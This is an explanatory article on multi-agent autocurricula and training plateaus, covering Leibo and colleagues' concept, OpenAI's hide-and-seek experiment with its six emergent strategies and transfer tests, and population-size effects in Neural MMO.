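# Emergent complexity and plateaus in multi-agent autocurricula

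## What is a multi-agent autocurriculum, and why might it produce skill without end?

A multi-agent autocurriculum is a series of challenges that learning agents create for one another as they adapt, with no designer setting the order. When one agent finds a better way to play, the others face a changed opponent, and what they learn in response gives the first agent a new problem. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced the term in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019). The paper, more a manifesto than a report of experiments, proposed that competition and cooperation can keep supplying the new problems that intelligence needs to grow.

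Some later work uses "autocurriculum" more broadly than in its original sense, in which the challenges come from the other learners. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) applies the term to a sequence of tasks that a video-language model picks after viewing recordings of the agents.

### The basic terms, in one game

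In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in an environment) learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favors the actions that earned more. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), a paper from OpenAI, applies this method to hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. The hiders get a head start. After that, they earn +1 at each step when no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earn the reverse. Each round, called an episode, lasts 240 steps. An agent's policy is the learned rule that turns what it observes into actions, usually by giving each possible action a probability. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

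The hide-and-seek world also contains boxes and ramps. These provide affordances, which are actions that an environment's rules or physics allow, such as climbing a ramp or locking a box in place. Agents get no reward for touching these objects, so the objects matter only if they help a team hide or seek.

Baker and colleagues trained their agents by self-play, in which an agent's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. The opponents therefore tend to be about as good as the learner throughout training.

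Now treat each team as a single player, and let u(h, s) stand for the hiders' expected total reward when they use policy h and the seekers use policy s. Leaving aside a penalty for straying out of the play area, the seekers' expected reward is −u(h, s). One side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, which makes the game zero-sum. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, give the general condition, which for this game comes down to

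u(h′, s) ≤ u(h, s) ≤ u(h, s′)

for every other hiding policy h′ and every other seeking policy s′. The hiders cannot raise u by switching, and the seekers cannot lower it. If both teams reach such a pair of policies, neither has a reason to change, and the supply of new challenges dries up. In complex games, as Zhang and colleagues note, finding an equilibrium is generally beyond computation, so training may go on for a very long time without reaching one.

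### The Go player with no opponent

Leibo and colleagues argue that if intelligence is the ability to adapt to many complex environments, then an agent on its own can become more intelligent only as fast as people supply new ones. Building environments is slow, much like designing video games. They call this shortage the "problem problem". When they wrote, agents had already learned to cross virtual mazes, forage over rough ground and pass memory tests from psychology, but people had to build those environments.

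They illustrate this with Go played without an opponent. A single player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is a ring of stones along the edge. A learner will find it by trial and error, and after that there is nothing more to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones block Black's expansion and the value of a move depends on how White will respond. The resulting game has occupied people for millennia. Baker and colleagues gave much the same reason for choosing competition, saying that a lone agent has little room to improve once it has solved its task.

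In the usual view of reinforcement learning, an agent must trade off exploiting the best policy it knows against exploring others, which loses reward in the meantime. Random exploration seldom helps with complicated behavior, because the agent is very unlikely to find a long, useful sequence of actions by chance.

Leibo and colleagues describe another route. They define a challenge as a change in the value of one policy relative to others. Suppose a hider stays out of sight in six games out of ten by running, and in five out of ten by crouching behind a box. If the seekers never change, it will keep running. But if they learn to chase and running then works in only two games out of ten, a hider that simply prefers the more successful policy will switch to crouching. It will then spend its time among boxes, in situations it had rarely met before, where there may be more to learn. Leibo and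 colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". The agent reaches new situations without ever choosing to explore, because its old policy no longer works as well.

An agent has to choose a strategy and also work out how to carry it out through elementary movements. Each time an opponent changes strategy, the learner faces a new problem of this second kind. Solving it can free the learner from a local optimum, a policy that performs better than any slight variation of it, even though a very different policy would do much better.

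Leibo and colleagues' best evidence came from board games. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by self-play without human games to copy. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind described its 40 days of training. The program found the corner sequences that human players had refined over thousands of years, and later dropped some of them in favor of its own, which professionals now study. This shows that self-play can go beyond what people know, but it is weaker evidence for progress without end, since 40 days is a short time in a game as large as Go.

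### Rivals outside, trouble inside

Leibo and colleagues call a rival who changes strategy an exogenous challenge, meaning one that comes from outside the learner. They also describe endogenous challenges, which arise inside a group when its members compete or fail to coordinate. The group can be anything that adapts as a whole and is made of parts that also adapt, such as a body that has to restrain cells that would multiply at its expense, or a village that has to keep herders from overgrazing the common pasture.

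The pasture example shows how such challenges could form a series. Each herder keeps the whole benefit of an extra animal and bears only a share of the damage, so each adds animals until the grass is gone. One herder's restraint changes too little to matter. An institution helps, meaning a rule or norm that many people follow at once, such as a fine for overgrazing. But somebody has to enforce the fine, which takes effort, and everyone would rather leave it to the others. The village may appoint watchmen, but then someone must supervise them. Leibo and colleagues suspect that solving one social dilemma always raises another somewhere else, and that the problems grow steadily in scope.

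The paper answers several objections to that suspicion. In some models, punishing takes so little effort that the second dilemma never arises, but the paper replies that watching for offenders takes a lot of effort in many real commons. In other models, the punishment is a bad reputation, but the paper replies that reputations can be faked, which creates a new problem. These answers are reasonable but don't prove the suspicion, and the paper lists as an open question whether the property can be stated formally or tested. From simulations it offers only "hints" of a first step, such as an experiment in which some agents learned to sanction others who took too much from a shared resource.

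Most later experiments study rivals. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) observe in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* that earlier studies of autocurricula used either pure competition or fixed teams whose members cooperated fully. The endogenous half of the argument has been tested much less.

### The authors' own reservations

Leibo and colleagues recognized that rivals may stop posing new problems. The plainest case is rock-paper-scissors. When a population favors rock, agents learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. The details of play may differ in each cycle, but the underlying challenges repeat. Such an autocurriculum, they write, "endlessly chases its own tail". *MatrixWorld* (2023), which presents a test platform for pursuit and evasion, similarly argues that a new challenge is not necessarily harder than the last one, and that adapting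 to it does not necessarily make an agent more capable.

Forgetting can cause the same circling in games that are otherwise suited to progress. If an agent forgets how to beat an old strategy, that strategy can come back and win. Successful self-play systems therefore train against many varied past opponents as well as the latest one. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this wastes time on past versions that are too weak or too strong to teach agents anything, and how newer methods pick the more challenging opponents more often.

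The number of possible strategies also matters. When it is small, Leibo and colleagues expect rivalry to settle near a Nash equilibrium. In Go and chess, where it is finite but enormous, they write that self-play "really does seem" able to keep producing novelties.

If competition alone were enough, other apes should have accumulated inventions as people have, since competition runs all through nature. The paper's explanation is that humans have an exceptionally long cultural memory. People copy one another accurately, so an invention that helps survival spreads, the population grows, and the crowding creates pressure for further inventions. A larger population is also less likely to lose a technique when one master artisan dies. On this account, competition keeps creating problems, and a society that remembers its solutions doesn't have to learn the same thing twice. This is a hypothesis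 about human history, and the paper ends with the question of how to create such a loop in a computer.

Five years later, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, again including Leibo, were more pessimistic about rivalry, concluding in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) that arms races alone yield limited innovation. They argue that as skill rises in two-player zero-sum games, the strategies worth playing shrink to a small set that beat one another in a cycle, and the agents stop having new experiences. They put their hopes in richer social life, above all in language, which lets a group store and recombine what its members have learned. They also said that the multi-agent algorithms of the time still failed to make innovations build on one another.

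### What a plateau is, and what can cause one

A plateau is a stretch of training in which no new strategic skill appears, whatever the reward curve does. The curve is an unreliable measure of skill because rewards in a contest are relative. Two players who improve at the same rate will each keep winning half their games, so the curve stays flat while both get better. One side's reward can also rise while it learns nothing, if the other side gets worse. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004), a thesis on competing populations of evolving programs, makes the same criticism of the usual graph of fitness over time.

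An open-ended process, the opposite of a permanent plateau, keeps producing things that are both new and learnable, with no known end. The definition includes learnability because random noise is always new, but nothing can be learned from it.

A plateau can have four causes:

- Exhaustion: the environment contains no further useful strategies.
- Learner limit: useful strategies exist, but the algorithm, network or compute cannot find them.
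- Cycling: strategies keep replacing one another, but old ones return.
- Disengagement: one side wins or loses so reliably that neither gets a useful learning signal.

Tic-tac-toe is a clear case of exhaustion. Two perfect players always draw, and no amount of further practice will turn up anything better.

A limit in the learner can look the same from outside as a limit in the game. In hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues found that training never converged when each update used too small a batch of experience, although larger batches succeeded under the same rules and physics. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how well language-model agents learn unfamiliar games, gives an example from outside self-play. In one game, players combine ingredients to make increasingly valuable gems. After several failed attempts, an agent running on the model Opus 5 concluded that higher-value gems could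 not be made, and kept repeating the recipes it knew. The agent mistook its own limit for a limit of the game, and researchers can make the same mistake when training plateaus.

Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) demonstrated disengagement in *Caring versus Sharing*. They evolved two populations of 25 strings, each 100 digits long and initially all zeros. A string won a contest by having more ones than its opponent, and winners left more offspring. Mutation favored one population, turning its mutated digits into ones 75% of the time, against 50% for the other. In a typical run, the favored population began to win every contest. Its members then all had perfect scores and their opponents all scored zero, so selection could not favor any string over others in its own population. From about generation 250 to 500, both populations drifted back toward the number of ones that mutation alone would produce,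 which shows that disengagement can destroy skill as well as halt its growth.

Cartlidge and Bullock then changed the scoring to reward members of the favored population most for winning three-quarters as often as the member with the most wins. The two sides stayed engaged for the whole run, and both reached a higher standard. This was a toy problem, and larger populations or more opponents per contestant also made disengagement rarer. Even so, the result goes against the intuition that contestants learn most from the toughest opponent.

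### Does competition create skill or draw it out?

Rosseau and colleagues restate the hopeful view in its strong form, that in theory innovation in an autocurriculum can grow without bound, limited only by the environment's strategy space and the agents' capacity to learn. These two limits are the same as exhaustion and the learner limit, and they may largely determine how far innovation goes. An opponent makes Go far richer, but the rules still fix every possible game in advance. Perhaps opponents only force a learner to find what the environment already permitted. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) is consistent with this, since it makes open-endedness depend on whether an agent can keep acquiring useful information about its environment.

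In a variant of hide-and-seek in *AgentGarten* (2026), agents that began with general prior knowledge came to use tools in ways similar to those in the original experiment. This suggests that the game's physics strongly influenced the behavior of both sets of agents, but the evidence is weak because the prior knowledge could have included accounts of the original experiment.

The best example for the view that opponents create skill comes from nature. Early photosynthesizers released most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and many later organisms came to depend on it. One group's innovation expanded what others could do, whereas Go players cannot expand what the board allows. The two views lead to different predictions. If opponents only bring out skills that the environment already allows, a contest in a fixed world should stop producing new strategies once its affordances run out, however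 long training continues, and should start again when somebody adds more. If opponents create skill, new strategies should keep appearing without anyone adding to the world.

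## What did the hide-and-seek agents learn, and why did they stop at six strategies?

Hide-and-seek is a good case for studying plateaus because Baker and colleagues fixed the objects, physics and scoring at the start of training, so any new problem an agent met later came from other agents. Six strategies appeared over roughly 460 million games, and no seventh had appeared when the run ended about 40 million games later.

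### The rules

The game runs in MuJoCo, a program that simulates how solid bodies move and collide. One to three hiders face one to three seekers among two ramps and three to nine boxes, at least three of them elongated. There are also immovable walls and rooms. Each game has a new random layout, so the agents cannot memorize one arrangement.

For the first 96 of the 240 steps, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward. The hiders can use this preparation phase to run away or rearrange the world. After that, teammates share their reward. A hider that is out of sight still gets −1 if a seeker can see its teammate, so hiders have a reason to help one another. Any agent that goes too far outside an 18-meter square gets −10.

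An agent can push itself in any horizontal direction, turn, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Nobody can move a locked object, and only the team that locked it can unlock it. An agent sees other agents and objects only when they are in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it, though it also has 30 sensors that measure the distance to its surroundings.

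In the main experiments, all the agents used the same neural network as their policy, each acting on its own observations and memory. Agents with separate networks also reached all six stages, but needed more experience. Training also used a second network, the value function, to estimate how much reward an agent could expect from its current situation. If an action turns out better than the estimate, the training algorithm makes that action more likely. Only the value function had access to the whole world, including objects behind walls. The agents need only the policy to play.

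### Six strategies in order

At first the agents moved about aimlessly. Then the seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run away.

After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts. During the preparation phase they pushed boxes together or against a wall, locked them and stayed inside. Hiders on the same team often fetched one box each.

The forts held for about another 75 million games, until the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort, climb it and jump in. After only about 10 million more games, the hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the play area, lock them there and build their fort far away.

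The seekers could neither move the ramps nor unlock them, and the boxes were too high to climb without one, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. They could still climb a locked ramp, though, and after about 380 million games in all, they learned to drag an unlocked box over to one. A seeker would climb the ramp, step onto the box, ride it across the arena to the fort and jump inside. The researchers called this box surfing.

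Surfing works because the simulated agents move by applying a force directly to their own bodies, without pushing against anything, so they can move even when they are off the ground. Grabbing a box ties the agent to it, so an agent that stands on a box, grabs it and moves forward takes the box along. A person who stood on a crate and pulled at it would go nowhere, because their feet would push the crate back as hard as their hands pulled it forward.

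The hiders eventually learned to lock all the unused boxes, as well as the ramps, before building their shelter. Quanta Magazine reports that they reached this last stage at 458 million games. They took far longer to learn this than to learn the defense against ramps, perhaps because they had to lock many more objects in the same 96 steps. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a lone hider did.

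The hiders' strategies accumulated, unlike those in rock-paper-scissors. At the end of the run, the hiders were still building forts and locking ramps, and they had also learned to lock boxes.

These figures are all rough. They add up to about 110 million games before ramp defense appeared, but when Baker and colleagues measured the effect of scale, their default setup needed 132.3 million games to reach that stage. That took 31.7 billion frames (steps of the simulation) and 34 hours of training. Thor Benson reported in the magazine Inverse in 2019 that the agents played nearly 500 million games in five days, about 4,000 at a time.

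The reward curve would have been a poor guide to the stages. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to defend against surfing, and Baker and colleagues think this was because teams of one or two often ran out of time before locking every box. They therefore described the stages from the agents' behavior, and tracked how far the agents moved ramps and boxes and how many they locked. *Ready or Not*, a short news summary of the experiment, calls the final hiding strategy "unbeatable", but that can only be true for teams that finish locking in time.

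### The same world without an opponent

The training algorithm was standard. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss firm Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he saw "no groundbreaking methods" in the work, and asked whether the results should surprise anyone after similar successes in the video games Dota and StarCraft. If the method was ordinary, the strategies must owe much to the simulated world, the competition between agents, or both.

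Baker and colleagues tried to separate the two by training agents in nearly the same world without opponents. These agents received a reward for exploring, which researchers call intrinsic motivation. In the simplest version, count-based exploration, a program counts how often the agent has been in each situation and gives it a larger reward for reaching those it has rarely been in.

The results depended heavily on how a situation was defined. When the definition included only the boxes' positions, a lone agent learned to navigate and moved the boxes a lot. When it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything that one to three agents could observe, the agents moved less and hardly interacted with the boxes. This is probably because so many details can vary that an agent finds "new" situations without doing anything interesting. A more elaborate method, random network distillation,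 rewards agents for reaching situations that a network predicts badly. It did only slightly better when given everything the agents could observe.

So a designer who wants an exploring agent to play with boxes has to build in some hint that boxes matter, which the hide-and-seek agents didn't need. OpenAI, which ran the experiment, says the exploring agents moved objects around with no apparent direction, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters.

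How far an agent moves a box is a crude measure of whether it is doing anything useful, and "no apparent direction" is the judgment of people watching videos. Still, the researchers gave exploration a fair chance. They even started the exploring agents and their objects in one quarter of the play area so that the agents would have somewhere new to go. The physics allowed forts in both cases, but only agents with opponents had a reason to build them. On this evidence, competition determined which of the world's affordances the agents learned to use but did not add new ones.

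### Skills that stayed in the game

A hider that can build a fort in 96 steps might be expected to be good at building things. Baker and colleagues tested this with five tasks that used the same bodies, senses and kinds of object as hide-and-seek:

- Object Counting: watch six boxes slide to the left or right until a wall conceals them, and report how many went each way.
- Lock and Return: find a box in an area with six rooms, lock it and go back to the starting point.
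- Sequential Lock: lock four boxes in the right order, which the agent has to discover, using ramps to get in and out of rooms without doors.
- Construction from Blueprint: place a box on each of up to four marked sites.
- Shelter Construction: build a shelter around a cylinder.

The researchers took networks trained on hide-and-seek, replaced the final layer and trained them further on each task. For the counting task, they trained only the new output layer and left the rest of the network unchanged. They compared these networks with networks trained from scratch and networks first trained with count-based exploration.

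The hide-and-seek networks did slightly better on Lock and Return, Sequential Lock and Construction from Blueprint than both the networks trained on exploration and those trained from scratch. On Object Counting, they did slightly worse than the networks trained on exploration. On Shelter Construction, they ended up no better than the networks trained from scratch and took slightly longer to get there, which is surprising because they had already been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games.

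Baker and colleagues think the network's skills were entangled and so were hard to reuse separately. They suspect that the gains on three tasks came from what the network had learned about perceiving its surroundings, and that improving on the other two would have required it to reuse skills. OpenAI makes a similar point about construction. It says the agent could clearly position objects precisely, but could not apply this skill in another task after a little further training.

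The researchers also ran the tests on networks saved at each of the six stages. Scores on Lock and Return rose with every stage, and the stage-six network did 20% better than the stage-one network, so memory and navigation seem to have improved throughout. On Object Counting, the stage-one network did far better than any other, and the later networks had lost the ability. Performance on the two construction tasks depended little on the stage. Agents that had learned only to run and chase, without using tools, did about as well as agents that had mastered forts, ramps and surfing.

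These results are averages over three training runs for most tasks, and this kind of retraining may not reveal every skill a network has. Still, they are a reason not to treat the six stages as six steps up in general ability. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to a particular niche or to give them an animal's ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The agents got much better at hide-and-seek but only a little better at other tasks.

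### What the number of stages depended on

Baker and colleagues repeated the training with less and less variety in the world, keeping the batch size (the amount of experience used for each update of the network) constant. The number of stages fell from six to two.

| Walls | Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | 6 |
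| Random | 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | 6 |
| Random | 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | 6 |
| None | 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | 4 |
| None | 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | 2 |
| None | 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | 2 |
| None | 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | 2 |

In some of the reduced versions, hiders ran away and held a box in front of them as a moving shield, a simpler strategy than building a fort.

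The researchers explain the pattern by how agents explore. Only a very specific series of actions with a tool earns any extra reward, and variety seems to help agents come across it. Presumably some random layouts make a fort easy to build by accident. But the figures only partly fit this explanation. As long as the random walls were there, varying the team sizes or the number and shape of the boxes made no difference. Removing the walls did make a difference, but it reduced variety and also left hiders with less to build with, since they often use a wall as one side of a fort.

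The drop from four stages to two is more informative because neither version had walls. One version had teams of one to three agents, and the other had only one agent per team. Every game in the second version could also have occurred in the first, with the same physics and objects. One-on-one games may offer fewer useful strategies, since a lone hider has less time to build. Or perhaps agents need practice in larger teams to discover strategies that would also work alone, in which case the two-stage plateau was a limit of the learner.

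Other experiments kept the environment the same and varied the batch size. By default, each update used 64,000 chunks of experience, each ten steps long. With 32,000 chunks, agents learned nearly as much per game, but training took longer. OpenAI reports that agents trained with 16,000 or 8,000 chunks failed to reach ramp defense "in the allotted number of episodes", so a longer run might have succeeded.

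The agents also learned more slowly when Baker and colleagues restricted the value function to what the agent itself could see. They took 89.2 million games to start using ramps, compared with 76.6 million with full information, and never progressed further with the same amount of computation. An observer who knew only this version of the experiment might have concluded that there were no strategies left to learn after ramp use.

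Changes to the network had a milder effect. The default network uses self-attention, which relates each object to all the others. A simpler network took 145.4 million games to reach ramp defense instead of 132.3 million, but it needed less computation and so got there sooner, in 30.8 hours instead of 34. Seemingly minor rule changes could matter more. Changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, or letting each agent lock objects only for itself instead of for its team, could drastically increase the experience needed.

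In one version of the game, the agents plausibly did run out of strategies to learn. Baker and colleagues built a much simpler arena with a single room in one corner, one or two doors, two boxes and one ramp, which the agents could not lock. The first four stages appeared here too, with a different defense against ramps. The hiders pulled the ramp into the room and then blocked the doors with the boxes, which left the seekers outside with no ramp to climb and no loose box to move. Unless the physics allows another unexpected exploit, the seekers can learn nothing more that would get them in.

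### Changing what the agents play for

Three more variants added food to the game. In one, hiders could earn extra reward by eating from a group of five pellets in the center, but only while the whole team was out of sight. The hiders learned to build their forts around the food. Food consumption fell as the seekers learned to chase, rose when the hiders built forts, leveled off when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to keep the ramps away.

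This variant produced four stages, with no surfing. Training may simply have ended too early for surfing to appear. The published curves for this variant stop at 400 million games, and in the main game surfing appeared only at 380 million. The result therefore doesn't establish that the food reduced the number of strategies the agents could learn.

In another variant, each pellet vanished when a hider ate it and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square, so the hiders needed a fort large enough to enclose the whole square. They learned to build one within 15 billion samples of experience when the square's sides were a sixth as long as those of the play area, but needed 45 billion when the sides were a fifth as long. When the sides were a quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

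A slightly longer fence thus took three times as much experience to learn, and the hiders never built an even longer one. The eight boxes may have been too few, or may have taken too long to move into place. The hiders may also have been stuck in a local optimum. A small fort earns reward immediately, but a large fort earns none until every gap is closed, so a learner that improves in small steps can't get from one to the other.

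In the last variant, which had the most surprising result, Baker and colleagues scattered 50 pellets over a walled arena. Two seekers aimed only to eat the pellets, and three hiders only to stop them. The hiders had seven elongated boxes and 100 steps to prepare. The researchers hoped to see enormous forts around the food. Instead, after about 70 billion samples, the hiders learned to find the seekers before the seekers could move, push them into a corner and wall them in. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then quickly fetched a box without blocking its teammates' escape.

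This is relevant to the main game, where the seekers also cannot move for 96 steps and there are also elongated boxes and, usually, walls. Seekers enclosed in a corner cannot see anyone, yet enclosing them is not among the six strategies. It may not be worthwhile there, since hiders can be outnumbered and interior walls may get in the way. But if it would be worthwhile in even some layouts, the agents had not found every useful strategy when training ended.

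### Had the game run out of strategies?

Baker and colleagues suspected that ramp defense would be the last stage, according to Quanta Magazine, but the agents went on to develop more strategies. OpenAI admits that it did not know the environment supported some of the strategies that emerged. In the paper's closing discussion, the researchers nevertheless call the strategy space "inherently bounded" and say that agents will probably not get past six stages unless somebody extends the environment.

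There is a decent argument for the second forecast. Once the hiders complete their defense against surfing, they have locked every ramp and box, and only they can unlock them. The seekers can then move nothing but themselves, much like the seekers shut out of the corner room. The second forecast was also better informed than the first, because by then the researchers had seen surfing and knew what the simulation's physics allowed.

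But the same sort of argument failed before. After the hiders learned ramp defense, the seekers also seemed to have lost their only tool, until they found they could ride a box. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of several other odd behaviors in the simulation. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Hiders learned to remove ramps from play, which Benson describes as pushing them through the outside walls. In rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders picked up a box and ran away with it indefinitely.

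None of these tricks counts among the six stages, and the −10 penalty ruled out the last one. The count of six therefore applies to one version of the game, in which the designers had already closed at least one loophole. Different rules could have produced more or fewer strategies.

A bounded environment can still contain undiscovered strategies. Go is bounded, and players still find new ways to play it. In hide-and-seek, even at the end of the run, lone hiders often could not lock everything in time, so a better plan could still have helped them, such as a way to decide which boxes to leave unlocked.

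The length of the run is the weakest part of the case that the agents had exhausted the available strategies. Between ramp defense and box surfing, they played about 270 million games without producing a new strategy. The physics had allowed surfing from the first game, so this plateau was caused by a limit of the learners. The sixth strategy appeared at 458 million games, and the curves that Baker and colleagues published end at 500 million, so training continued for only about 42 million more. That is less than a sixth of the earlier wait, or about eleven hours at the speed they reported for the default setup.

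If the researchers had stopped 42 million games after ramp defense appeared, they would have reported four strategies and wrongly concluded that the agents had reached a limit. To wait as long after the sixth strategy as the agents had taken to move from ramp defense to the next one, they would have had to continue to about 730 million games. Even then, the lack of a new strategy would not have proved that none remained. They inferred that none did from the rules and their knowledge of the simulation. They may well have been right, but they did not test this, for instance by training new seekers against the final hiders.

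Danny Lange, then a vice president at the video game company Unity Technologies, told Quanta Magazine that he saw nothing to prevent tool use from growing more complex. That is hard to believe if the agents have only the same two ramps and nine boxes. The researchers hoped for more complexity from richer worlds, and they released their code so that others could build them. Quanta Magazine also suggested adding more players. Baker agreed that tens, hundreds or thousands of agents would be a challenge. Each would need its own algorithm, and the project would need far more computing power.

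## Do larger populations keep the pressure going? The evidence from Neural MMO

Hide-and-seek has at most six agents playing at once, while the first experiments in Neural MMO put up to 128 learning agents in one world. Neural MMO can therefore help show whether more rivals keep agents learning for longer. It is a research platform that began at OpenAI, named after massively multiplayer online games (MMOs), in which hundreds or more people compete and trade in a shared world. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) describe the first version in *Neural MMO*. They built it to imitate nature's arms races on a small scale.

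### A world without enough food

The world is a grid of tiles. A program generates each map from random noise, which produces irregular patches of grass, forest, water, stone and lava. Agents start at the edge of the map and see the 15 by 15 tiles around them. At each tick, or step of the game, an agent can move one tile and make one attack.

An agent begins with 32 units of food, 32 of water and 10 of health. It uses one unit of food and one of water per tick. Once either runs out, it loses one point of health per tick, or two if both have, so an agent that did nothing would die within about 40 ticks. The map's water never runs out, but food can become scarce. An agent that steps onto a forest tile gains five units of food and strips the tile, which then has only a 2.5% chance of growing back at each tick.

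Agents have three kinds of attack, and those that reach farther do less damage. A melee attack does 10 points of damage, enough to kill a healthy agent, but reaches only adjacent tiles. A ranged attack does 2 points at up to two tiles. A mage attack does 1 point at up to three tiles, but it freezes the target for two ticks, which gives the attacker time to escape or to move in and kill it. For every point of damage, the attacker takes a unit of food and a unit of water from the victim.

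Agents earn +1 for each tick they stay alive and nothing for eating, exploring or fighting. Suarez and colleagues note that survival is trivial for a single agent, since it has all the food to itself. Other agents make survival hard, as opponents do in Go, because they soon strip the nearby forest and each agent has to find food that others have not reached.

### Why a longer life does not mean better play

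The agents learn to maximize their average lifetime, but this is a poor measure of their skill because it also depends on the number and skill of their rivals. A mediocre agent can outlive an excellent one if its rivals are fewer and weaker.

Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, describe two hand-written programs, a forager and a fighter. Both gather food and water in the same way, but the fighter can also attack weaker agents and flee from stronger ones. When each program played only against copies of itself on small maps, the forager lived for 252 ticks on average and the fighter for 77. The fighter could do everything the forager could, but the agents around it could also attack it.

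The 2019 experiments avoided this problem with a method from commercial games, whose operators sometimes merge several servers into one. Suarez and colleagues put the populations from two separate training runs in the same worlds and compared how long each survived. Both populations faced the same crowding and shortage of food, so the one that survived longer was better, at least against that opposition. A server merge only ranks the populations, though, and doesn't measure how good either is in absolute terms.

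### What larger populations learned

The researchers trained populations with caps of 16, 32, 64 and 128 agents. When they merged the populations in pairs, the population trained with the higher cap always did better, regardless of how many agents were in the test world. *Neural MMO*, OpenAI's post announcing the platform, adds that DeepMind had independently observed similar effects.

But the four runs differed in number of species as well as number of agents. Each species had its own neural network, and there was one species for every 16 agents, so the largest population had eight species and the smallest had one. The tournament therefore cannot separate the effect of more agents from the effect of more species. The larger populations did win despite a disadvantage in training. Each update used the same total amount of experience, so having more species left a smaller batch for each network,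 and smaller batches generally made training less stable.

Suarez and colleagues varied the number of agents and the number of species separately on a single fixed map. Larger populations explored more of the map. When there were several species, each tended to settle in its own region, while a single species usually followed one deep path into the interior. The researchers explain that an agent cannot outplay members of its own species, since they all use the same network, so a species does best where there is enough food for all its members and few outsiders. Settling in different regions doesn't show that the species had learned different skills.

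The exploration effect was much weaker when the maps varied. Populations of 8, 32 and 128 all explored well, presumably because an agent that keeps meeting new maps has to search for food anyway. The tournament advantage remained, however. Suarez and colleagues concluded that exploring was not the hard part, and that small populations learned brittle policies that failed under stronger competition.

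In 2021 the researchers trained new populations for one day each, without combat. Agents from populations capped at 4 traveled an average of 7.7 tiles from their starting points and lived for 89 ticks. With a cap of 32, they traveled 11.4 tiles and lived for 144 ticks, and with a cap of 256, they traveled 15.4 tiles and lived for 227 ticks. When the researchers put agents from small populations into more crowded worlds, the agents stayed near their starting points and starved.

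None of these experiments tests for a long-run plateau. The 2019 runs lasted for a fixed number of lifetimes and the 2021 runs for one day. Larger populations had learned more when training stopped, but they may have reached the same limit sooner. To find out, the researchers would have had to train every population until it stopped improving and then compare their final performance.

### A magnifier needs something to magnify

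Suarez and colleagues wrote in 2019 that competition is "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself". Rivals strengthen the pressure to learn whatever an environment supports, but they cannot produce varied behavior in an environment that doesn't reward it. The paper compares environments to climates, where jungles support more species than deserts, and deserts more than the highest mountain peaks.

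The 2019 experiments give this claim little direct support because they mostly varied the population, not the world. The main change to the world was adding combat. Populations trained with combat easily beat populations that had only foraged, but the tournaments allowed combat, and the researchers called this a sanity check. A proper test would vary both the population and the world to see whether extra agents add more skill in a rich world than in a poor one. Hide-and-seek offers somewhat better evidence, since removing the walls cut the number of stages from six to four with the same team sizes.

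Go has a very plain world, yet adding a second player gives it great depth. This makes it a counterexample to the claim about rich environments, unless "rich" means that the rules allow many useful strategies, however few objects the environment contains. With that meaning, part of the claim is true by definition, and the rest is a practical warning that adding agents will not make up for a badly chosen game.

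The 2021 version of Neural MMO was a better illustration. It added armor, skills that improve with use, and scripted creatures called non-player characters. The only reward was −1 for dying. Agents on small maps first learned to forage and explore, then to fight one another, and finally to pick out the passive creatures, which drop equipment and don't fight back. Suarez and colleagues attributed this sequence to a multi-agent autocurriculum, though they did not train a lone agent for comparison. The amount of equipment agents collected kept rising throughout training, even as their average lifetime fell, so they had not reached a plateau when the run ended.

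The researchers expected that adding more game systems would lead to more complex behavior. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) describes a later platform that relies even more on the game itself, with a handful of agents cooperating on a task made difficult by fixed game mechanics. The paper contrasts this with Neural MMO, where most of the complexity comes from interactions between agents.

### When the world sets the population

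In Neural MMO, the researchers choose the population cap and the game replaces agents that die. In nature, the food supply limits how many animals can live. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated worlds that work more like nature, with populations of over 60,000. The agents receive no reward. An agent that collects enough resources can copy itself, with small random changes to its neural network, and agents that collect too little die.

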